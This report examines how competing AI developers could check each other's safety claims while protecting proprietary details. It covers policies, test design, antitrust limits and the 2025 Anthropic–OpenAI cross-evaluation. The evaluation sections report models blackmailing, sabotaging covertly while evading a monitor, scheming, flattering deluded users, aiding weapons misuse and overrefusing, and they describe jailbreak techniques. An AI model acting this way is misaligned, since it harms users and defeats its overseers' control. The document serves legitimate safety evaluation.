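# Verifying safety claims between competing AI developers without revealing proprietary details

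## Why rival developers need to check each other, and what stands in the way

Verification between AI developers means that one company checks a competitor's claims about the safety of its AI systems. These companies build the most capable general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. A safety claim is a statement that could turn out to be false about a model, a safeguard, a practice or a decision not to do something. For instance, a developer may claim that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, that a filter blocks requests for such help, that the developer monitors every training run of a certain kind, or that it halted a run in September. Most of the evidence for such claims is on the developer's own computers, alongside its trade secrets, so rivals rarely see it.

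This matters to developers because caution slows their work and uses computing power, and a developer will accept these burdens more readily if it knows that its rivals accept them too. OpenAI described such burdens in 2026. In July, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the company also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of cyberattack capability in its own rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold, and it estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI's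 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, says that the company's new requirements slow the release of models, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back.

Twelve days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company makes such decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and that a further pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, under which a careful developer would not lose ground. Yet a competitor can confirm very little of this account from outside, because when a developer pauses a training run, outsiders see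 only that no model is released, which can happen for many reasons.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level, it requires them during development as well. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to validate that they are.

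When OpenAI announced the framework, it mentioned only a rival that *releases* a high-risk system, and critics fastened on that line, as Fortune (2025) reported. The full text reaches further, since it also covers a system that a rival has built and kept to itself, which outsiders can hardly observe at all. The clause also requires two comparisons. OpenAI would have to know that the rival's safeguards fall short of those it had committed to, and then that its own reduced safeguards still exceed the rival's. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI tells its internal Safety Advisory Group to consider "any public evidence" of the safeguards that other developers apply. Public evidence is thin material for a rigorous confirmation of either point. (OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, so the 2025 wording may not last.)

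The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, whatever other developers did, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, changed this commitment, which Anthropic attributed to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

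Under the changed text, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, though Semafor described the change as the end of the company's pledge to pause. Both situations involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It then delays as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that its lead is significant.
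- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument themselves. It then delays as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

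OpenAI's clause lets it relax its safeguards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's requires it to tighten its own when its rivals are careful. Applying either clause requires knowing how careful rivals are, and that information is missing. The clauses also give a careful developer a selfish reason to prove its care, because convincing proof would remove OpenAI's grounds for relaxing and help oblige Anthropic to keep up. The strength of this incentive depends on how long the policies last. Both are voluntary, and Anthropic has already rewritten its own once because of competition.

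### Illustration: when caution pays

An invented example shows how a check could change a decision. Two developers each choose to be careful or to race, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists the developer's payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival is careful. Caution yields 4 against a careful rival and nothing against a racing one, so its expected payoff is 4*p*. Racing has an expected payoff of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Caution does at least as well as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least two thirds.

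So a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or to race will race, because racing has an expected value of 2.5 and caution only 2, although both would be better off if both were careful. If a credible check raises its estimate that the rival is careful to 80%, caution is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so the developer will choose caution. To get from even odds to the two-thirds threshold, it needs a result that is at least twice as likely to come from a careful rival as from a racing one. A check that every developer passes would not change its estimate. Both sides need to be checked, because the rival faces the same choice and will be careful only if it thinks the developer is likely enough to be careful too.

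Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the conclusion depends on its payoffs. If the reward for racing against a careful rival rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Knowing what the rival is doing then doesn't help by itself; someone would have to penalize racing or reward caution. Nobody has measured which game the real companies are playing. What OpenAI and Anthropic write about themselves fits the assurance game, but a company that intended to race regardless would have reason to write the same.

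### Two demands on any check

The prover is the developer whose safety claim is being checked. The verifier is the party that wants to know whether the claim is true, here usually a rival developer. Two companies that check each other take each role in turn.

Any check between rival developers must catch false claims and keep proprietary details secret. It is easy to do only one of these. If a developer opened all its files, a false claim would be hard to sustain, but its proprietary details would be revealed. Repeating the claim in a signed letter would protect those details but wouldn't convince anyone who already doubted it.

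OpenAI's new monitoring shows how verification can conflict with confidentiality. In August 2026 OpenAI stated that it requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models of a certain capability or higher use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. To check that the monitoring covers all the relevant runs, a rival would need a complete list of them, which would reveal OpenAI's research programme. To check that the detectors work, the rival would want to examine them and the activity they flagged, but a detailed description of a detector also shows how to evade it.

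### What each side has to keep secret

| Secret | Who holds it | What the other side could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model | Prover | Run or alter the model without its maker's safeguards, and skip the cost of training |
| Training methods, architecture, size and cost | Prover | Copy the techniques and work out how far ahead the prover is |
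| Training data and users' data | Prover | Reproduce the model's strengths, or expose private information |
| Unreleased results | Prover | Redirect its own research and time its own launches |
| Inner workings of safeguards | Prover | Find the gaps, or let someone else find them |
| Hazardous test questions and answers | Either side | Learn steps towards a weapon |
| Unpublished test questions | Usually the verifier | Train a model to pass the test without making it safer |

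The companies already treat much of this as confidential. Anthropic plans to let outside reviewers see nearly unredacted reports on the risks of its models, but forbids them to publish proprietary details such as architecture, cost or size. When OpenAI published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, it noted that even a summary statistic was competitively sensitive. Both companies also reserve the right to redact what they publish to protect intellectual property or safety. Rivals ordinarily see only the public version of a report, and Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" when that version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions.

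The verifier also has secrets to protect, though these are easier to overlook. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that its biological tests cover critical and sensitive information across five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. A set of such questions with correct answers is hazardous whoever holds it. An unpublished test also loses its value once the prover has it, because the prover can train on the questions, and a good score then shows only that it did. Very specific questions may also reveal what the verifier has seen its own models do.

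For weights, the security risk is at least as serious as the commercial one. Many safeguards against misuse, such as request filters, account checks and monitoring, are separate from the weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without these safeguards, and can train it further until it stops refusing requests. Even if a rival has no wish to do either, a copy on its servers gives thieves a second place to break into, guarded by people the prover did not choose and cannot supervise.

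Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights of models that could automate AI research roughly to SL4, the fourth of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. It would calibrate that protection to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and says that actors inside the regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. But rivals must check one another to make such a regime credible, and until it is, they still have to protect their weights from each other. They therefore most need methods that provide evidence about a model or practice without revealing the model or practice itself.

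### The question since 2020

The problem predates the models that now make it pressing. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop, listed questions that mechanisms for checking claims should help users, regulators, academics and developers to answer. The developers' question was whether they could verify that competitors would follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage. The report argued that verifiable claims would reduce the pressure to cut corners. Many developers had by then adopted ethical principles, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a company's actions matched them.

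Its proposed remedies fall into three groups, which still cover most of what rivals can try.

- Institutional mechanisms work on people's incentives and make their behaviour visible. They include auditing by third parties, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), bounties for people who find flaws, and the sharing of incidents. A later variant places outside evaluators inside a developer for weeks or months.
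- Software mechanisms concern particular AI systems. The report recommended audit trails that record how a developer built and used a system, research into interpreting a model's internal workings, and machine-learning techniques that protect private data.
- Hardware mechanisms concern the machines. They include secure hardware for running models, precise measurement of the computing power that a project uses, and more computing power for academic researchers, who could then test the industry's claims themselves.

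Auditing, secure hardware and the measurement of computing power are most relevant to rivals, because each can produce evidence about a developer without giving a competitor the underlying material.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* cautioned that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that even with a full set of verification mechanisms, governments and standards bodies would still need to align developers' incentives with the public interest. The second caution matches the version of the payoff example in which racing is always a developer's best choice. The report defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess through evidence and argument, which does not require mathematical certainty. Under this definition, a rival could check a statement that a named model scored below a stated threshold on a stated test, but not a promise to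 develop AI responsibly.

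## Agreeing what is to be proved and what may be exchanged

Before two rivals test anything, they have to agree on the statement the test will support or refute. Developers often phrase safety claims loosely, for example "our model will not help make a biological weapon". A rival can't check that, because the prover could explain away almost any bad result. It might reply that the tester used an old version, switched off a filter, or received an answer that wouldn't work in a laboratory. The two companies can rule out most of these excuses by writing down five things beforehand.

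| Element | What the companies write down | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact weights, with the standing instructions and filters around them | The prover submits a more cautious version than the one it uses |
| Property | The behaviour in question, and how a grader recognises it | "Help" could mean a textbook fact or a working protocol |
| Threshold | The number at which the claim becomes false | The prover can call any result good enough |
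| Test conditions | Which safeguards are on, who does the testing, with what tools and for how long | A weak test produces a good result |
| Period | The dates that the claim covers, and the changes that end it | An old result vouches for a model that has since changed |

The test conditions leave the most room for argument. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer can get from the product, while a test with them off measures what the model itself can do, which matters if someone steals the weights. The testers' effort also affects the result, because a model that refuses a plain question may answer it after many rewordings or a little extra training. Evaluators call drawing out such abilities "elicitation". A developer can get a reassuring result by doing too little of it, so the developer should state in its claim how many hours the testers spent on elicitation, which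 tools they used, and whether they could retrain the model.

The prover can fix the version by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The period a claim covers is harder to set, because a model in use rarely stays the same for long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading developers, warns that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A claim about biological weapons might lapse when the developer retrains the model, loosens a filter or lets customers train their own versions.

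The companies also have to decide who drafts the claim. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, puts the burden of proof on developers. It cites a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met "pre-established criteria". A prover that sets those criteria alone will tend to choose ones it expects to meet, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the measures. But a rival has a reason to set a threshold that nobody could meet, because that would delay or embarrass its competitor. If both companies have to pass the same test, each has less reason to make it too easy or too hard.

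### Four kinds of claim

The evidence needed to check a safety claim depends on whether the claim is about a model's behaviour, a safeguard, a company's practice or something the company is not doing.

To check how a model behaves, the verifier needs to run it. Black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs, is often enough to show that a model can do something. Showing that it can't is much harder, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the capability. A developer that claims its model lacks a capability therefore has to document how the testers tried to elicit it, as well as the score.

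A claim about a safeguard, such as "our filter blocks 99% of these requests", should be tested by people trying to get past it. People who want forbidden help will change their requests when refused, so testing with a fixed list of questions overstates how well the filter works. Useful evidence includes how many skilled people attacked the filter, for how long, and what they got through. The verifier should also ask how often the filter blocks harmless requests, since a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on forbidden ones.

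Testing the model reveals very little about company practice. To check a claim that a developer monitors every reinforcement learning run, an assessor has to look at procedures, logs and a sample of runs, and talk to the staff who do the monitoring. If the assessor picks 60 runs at random from a list of several thousand and finds that all were monitored, they can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the runs on the list were unmonitored. The assessor can't find runs that the developer left off the list by sampling it, so they also need to compare the list with a second source, such as records of computing power.

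A claim of abstention is the hardest to prove. A developer might claim that it has trained no model above a certain size since September, but no file could prove that. The verifier has to account for all the resources the company could have used, above all its computing power, and find too little left over for such a run. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so for now a rival that accepts a claim of abstention has to rely partly on the company's word.

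The loose promise about biological weapons could include all four kinds of claim. It could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that a filter blocks the answers, that staff screen the customers who get fuller access, or that nobody inside the company runs an unfiltered copy. Evidence for one of these does not support the others, so the companies should write them as separate claims.

### From a promise to a testable claim

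Suppose that the two companies decide to check the filter. They might settle on this wording:

> From 1 to 14 March, the version of model M frozen on 1 March, running with the same safeguards ordinary customers get, gives a usable answer to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests drawn at random from an agreed pool. Specialists wrote the requests to cover named stages of making a biological weapon. An answer is usable if two independent biologists agree that it would help a novice complete a step. Testers may reword each request up to five times, and a usable answer on any attempt counts as a failure. The result lapses if the developer retrains the model or changes a filter.

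One trial here is a request together with its rewordings. Let *p* be the true failure rate, meaning the share of requests in the pool that would produce a usable answer. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% probability:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

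The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit is about 0.1%, which is the threshold in the claim. A limit of 1% would take only 300 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.01% would take 30,000. One failure in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, so the test no longer establishes the claim.

This means that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through the test without a failure only about one time in twenty, not that the tested model has a 95% chance of being safe. The result also covers only the kind of request in the pool. If the specialists wrote every request in English, the test doesn't show what happens in Russian. It also can't rule out that a user could succeed by splitting a plan into twenty innocent-looking questions. Some models detect tests and behave differently in them, and running more trials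 can't correct for this.

The measured upper limit can be too low even for requests within the pool. Testers might reach 3,000 trials by writing 30 requests and making 100 small variations of each. If the model treats all the variations of a request alike, they have in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% rather than 0.1%. Similarly, if graders recognise only 80% of usable answers, a measured limit of 0.1% corresponds to a true limit of about 0.125%.

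The prover could also repeat the whole test and report only the best run. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has roughly an even chance of producing at least one run without failures in 14 attempts. The agreement should therefore require a record of every run, including abandoned ones.

The companies also have to consider what the threshold means in use. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who can make 1,000 independent requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one usable answer. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many attempts an attacker gets before the developer closes the account, and on how much one answer helps.

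A claim that the model lacks the ability needs a different test. The testers would switch off the safeguards and compare novices who use the model with novices who have only the internet and ordinary reference works. The threshold would be a difference between the two groups' results, so the zero-failure formula would not apply.

### How much of the result to disclose

The companies should agree before the test how much of the result the verifier will see.

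| Level | What the verifier learns | What the prover gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Whether the claim held | Very little beyond the claim itself |
| Score | How far the result was from the threshold | How capable an unreleased model is, or how leaky a filter |
| Redacted report | The methods, conditions and general kinds of failure | Some weak points, and hints about what the redactions cover |
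| Full report | All the evidence | Proprietary details, hazardous answers and ways around the safeguards |

A pass-or-fail answer reveals little unless the verifier can repeat the question with different thresholds. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so seven are enough to determine a score on a scale from 1 to 100. The agreement should therefore fix the threshold and limit the number of questions. A pass reported without a score also hides the margin, so a rival can't tell whether a model passed barely or easily. This matters less in the zero-failure test, where the only passing result is zero failures.

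Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would receive a summary or a redacted version. They also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Rival developers could reasonably have a trusted third party read everything and give the verifier its verdict with a full description of the test conditions. The verdict means little without that description, which reveals more about the test than about the model.

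The agreement also has to cover failed tests. If testers find a way around a filter, the prover will reasonably want time to fix it before anyone else learns of it. The final report should still state that the first attempt failed, or the verifier will mistake the second attempt for the first.

### Agreements that competition law may forbid

Because the two companies are competitors, American law restricts what they may agree to. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed proposals to slow AI development, explains that courts apply one of two tests. They treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms.

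Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement on pacing as a restriction of output. If the court saw nothing else in the agreement, a safety motive would probably not justify it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. Holland & Knight also stresses the form of the agreement. A court would look differently at companies that jointly fund safety research and each set their own timetable than at companies that promise one another to slow down.

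A check on whether a rival has kept its training paused comes much closer to this problem than a check on how a model behaves, which restrains nobody's output. Members of a cartel will restrict output only if they can tell when another member cheats, and a mutual check on pauses supplies that information. In the payoff example, verification worked by giving each developer enough confidence in the other's caution to be cautious itself. A plaintiff could describe this as policing an unlawful agreement.

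Plaintiffs have already brought such a case, though it does not depend on verification. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for coordinated pacing in an essay on 12 September 2026, and executives of rival companies endorsed the idea. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs date the coordination to July, when leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. These are allegations about public statements, and endorsing an essay is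 weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract. But the case shows that a developer that says it needs assurance about its rivals may be giving plaintiffs evidence against it.

An agreed safety threshold could also become a level that rivals agree not to exceed. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to do better than the law required on emissions, after they had worked together on technology to reduce them. Rivals that adopt a common test should therefore treat its threshold as a minimum that each company is free to exceed.

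### Information that rivals may exchange

Exchanging information can create antitrust risk for competitors even without an explicit promise, because the exchange may itself harm competition or help to prove a hidden agreement. The risk depends heavily on what they share. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful guide for sharing information about an AI model's vulnerabilities, incidents, malicious uses and defensive techniques. It considers discussions of capabilities, release dates, investment in training and the pace of innovation more likely to raise antitrust concerns.

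Several parts of a checkable claim are among the riskier things to exchange. Naming an unreleased version reveals to a rival that a release may be coming, and a score can reveal how capable the model is. A claim about a pause directly concerns the pace of development. The companies can reveal less by choosing models already on sale and disclosing only whether each one passed.

A third party can reduce the antitrust risk further, since the rival never sees the underlying data, but using an intermediary doesn't guarantee protection. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which hotel guests accused Atlantic City casinos of fixing room rates through shared software. A federal appeals court revived the suit in July 2026, partly because the casinos allegedly knew that their competitors were also feeding private data into the system. Another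 appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) finds that the central question in both rulings was whether the tool pooled competitors' non-public information. By analogy, an auditor should keep each developer's files separate and report only on that developer's claim. An auditor that ranked its clients' secret results and sent the ranking to all of them would take a larger risk.

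Aggregated figures also help, provided that readers can't work out any one company's data from them. In 1996 the two agencies set out conditions under which they would ordinarily not challenge surveys of prices and costs in health care, and other industries used these as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, using data more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, none could supply more than a quarter of any figure, and the results could not reveal any individual company's data. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but its conditions still show why averages do little to hide individual companies' figures in AI. If only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and recover the other's exactly. There may be too few frontier developers to meet the five-company minimum.

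Companies that operate in Europe also have to consider its rules. According to Mayer Brown, the European Commission can pursue collusion through algorithms without showing a formal agreement, because evidence of an information exchange may be enough.

### Joint research and its limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some antitrust protection to rivals that develop or run tests together. It covers joint ventures for activities including experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. A court must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason and can't treat it as automatically illegal. If the partners notify both antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses for the conduct they described, instead of the triple damages that antitrust law normally allows. The agencies then publish the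 partners' names and the venture's general purpose.

Two developers that built a shared biological test could plausibly qualify for the Act's protection, but an agreement to delay a release or limit training probably could not. The Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products, and most agreements that restrict their other research. It also excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need. The government can still sue a qualifying venture, and courts can order the conduct to stop. Holland & Knight therefore calls the protection only partial.

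Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that gives training details to a rival without confidentiality terms may lose that protection. A contract can forbid the verifier from using what it learns for anything except the check, but a breach is hard to prove because the law allows a company to develop the same technique independently. If the verifier's engineers read a competitor's files, the verifier may also later be sued over work they did independently. Companies negotiating a merger often give such files to a "clean team" of outside lawyers and experts who have no part in running the competing business, and rival developers could do the same.

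A confidentiality agreement addresses only the risk to trade secrets. If the law forbids two competitors to exchange certain plans, promising to keep the exchange private doesn't make it legal.

### The dispute over a safety exemption

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and that companies in democratic countries then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Any company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

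Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He and Amodei may disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, while Amodei's plan also included limits on progress, which carry much greater legal risk.

Current and former enforcers were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that requests for regulation together with an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", because they could protect established companies from challengers. Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any frontier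 developer with a specific concern.

The case for government action rests mainly on legal uncertainty. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The Justice Department's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance*, a release announcing an inquiry into a replacement, acknowledges that the withdrawal left businesses without guidance. Cautious lawyers may therefore advise a company against a harmless exchange. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, found that most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety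 against lost competition.

A developer that wants an answer about a particular check can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reports that the department has resumed issuing these letters. The process suits verification because the companies can describe the claim, the test and the disclosures in detail. But a letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, who can sue without the government's approval, as subscribers did in September.

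Congress could go further. In 2015 it protected the sharing of cyber vulnerabilities and incidents from antitrust law, and a draft bill of June 2026 would renew that protection, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a similar protection for AI companies that share information about loss of control, cyber or biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows that the bill was still under negotiation at the end of November. Even if it passes with this protection, it would not obviously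 cover an agreement on the pace of development, because the subjects Bloomberg lists are threats.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Rival developers already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), named six members in testimony to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI was not among them. All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary and says the Forum defined its scope with the members' experts and lawyers.

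The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that members may share. The first is vulnerabilities, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The second is threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it. The third is "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. The first two resemble the cyber information that the agencies approved for sharing in 2014. Sharing capabilities is more sensitive because revealing a dangerous ability also tells rivals how capable the model has become.

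In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the arrangement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) and improved safety protocols. This is the Forum's account of its own members' work. In an issue brief that May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share.

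This channel was built for warnings, which are easier for recipients to check than safety claims. A company that receives a jailbreak can test it on its own model. If a member reports that its new model has no dangerous biological abilities, the others can't check the claim unless they can test that model themselves.

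## Testing each other's models directly

The simplest way for a verifier to check a claim about a rival's model is to run its own tests on the model. The prover opens an account for the verifier, which sends test requests and reads the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, and no other pair of leading developers appears to have published such an exchange.

### The 2025 exercise

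In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran tests built for their own models on models the other already sold. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and a parallel post (OpenAI, 2025) reported OpenAI's the same day.

| | Anthropic as tester | OpenAI as tester |
|---|---|---|
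| Models tested | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, some filters relaxed | Public API, some filters relaxed |
| The rival model's written reasoning | Not available to the tests | Available, and quoted in the report |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, blackmail, sabotage | Obeying instructions, jailbreaks, factual errors, scheming |

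An API is the interface through which outside programmers send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its model, which would otherwise have blocked many test requests. The results therefore apply to the models, not to products such as ChatGPT, which can add further instructions and filters. The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

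### Anthropic's results

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated auditor, a variant of Claude Opus 4 that does not refuse requests. The auditor started from 250 short prompts, posed as users and invented settings for the model under test. It produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Claude Opus 4 then scored them, nearly always without any sign of which model it was scoring. Because the scores depended on a fairly arbitrary choice of prompts, Anthropic drew only broad comparisons from them.

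The worst results concerned misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials, make improvised bombs and plan attacks on sporting events when the standing instructions encouraged cooperation. A plain request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more, while o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much more cautious. Their caution occasionally led to inappropriate refusals, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios for o3 and less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to end up encouraging users who seemed delusional.

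Anthropic also used fictional scenarios in which a model could choose to do harm on its own initiative. In a version modified for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Because of the modification, these figures can't be compared with those for other models. Bowman and colleagues advise treating such tests as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how badly a model behaves overall.

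The SHADE-Arena test gave each model an innocent task and a harmful one, which it had to hide from a second model acting as monitor. Claude models succeeded at this sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's models. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to general competence, as measured with tools that did not suit OpenAI's models.

In the last experiment, another auditing agent investigated each model freely 50 times. It found OpenAI's models somewhat easier to misuse than Claude, and this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. Two of Anthropic's own methods therefore gave different results for o3, so a verifier that ran only one of them would have ranked the models differently depending on which it chose. Overall, Anthropic judged none of the models "egregiously misaligned" and rated o3 and o4-mini as well aligned as its own models or better.

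### OpenAI's results

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | A user tries to extract a secret from the model's standing instructions, or to make it break them | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000 at protecting a password. Claude slightly beat o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the standing instructions |
| Jailbreaking | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Rephrasing a request as a question about the past was the most effective attack on Claude |
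| Hallucination | Factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70% of questions. On questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers but also more false ones |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to lie or break a rule, run 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. The two companies' models barely differed |

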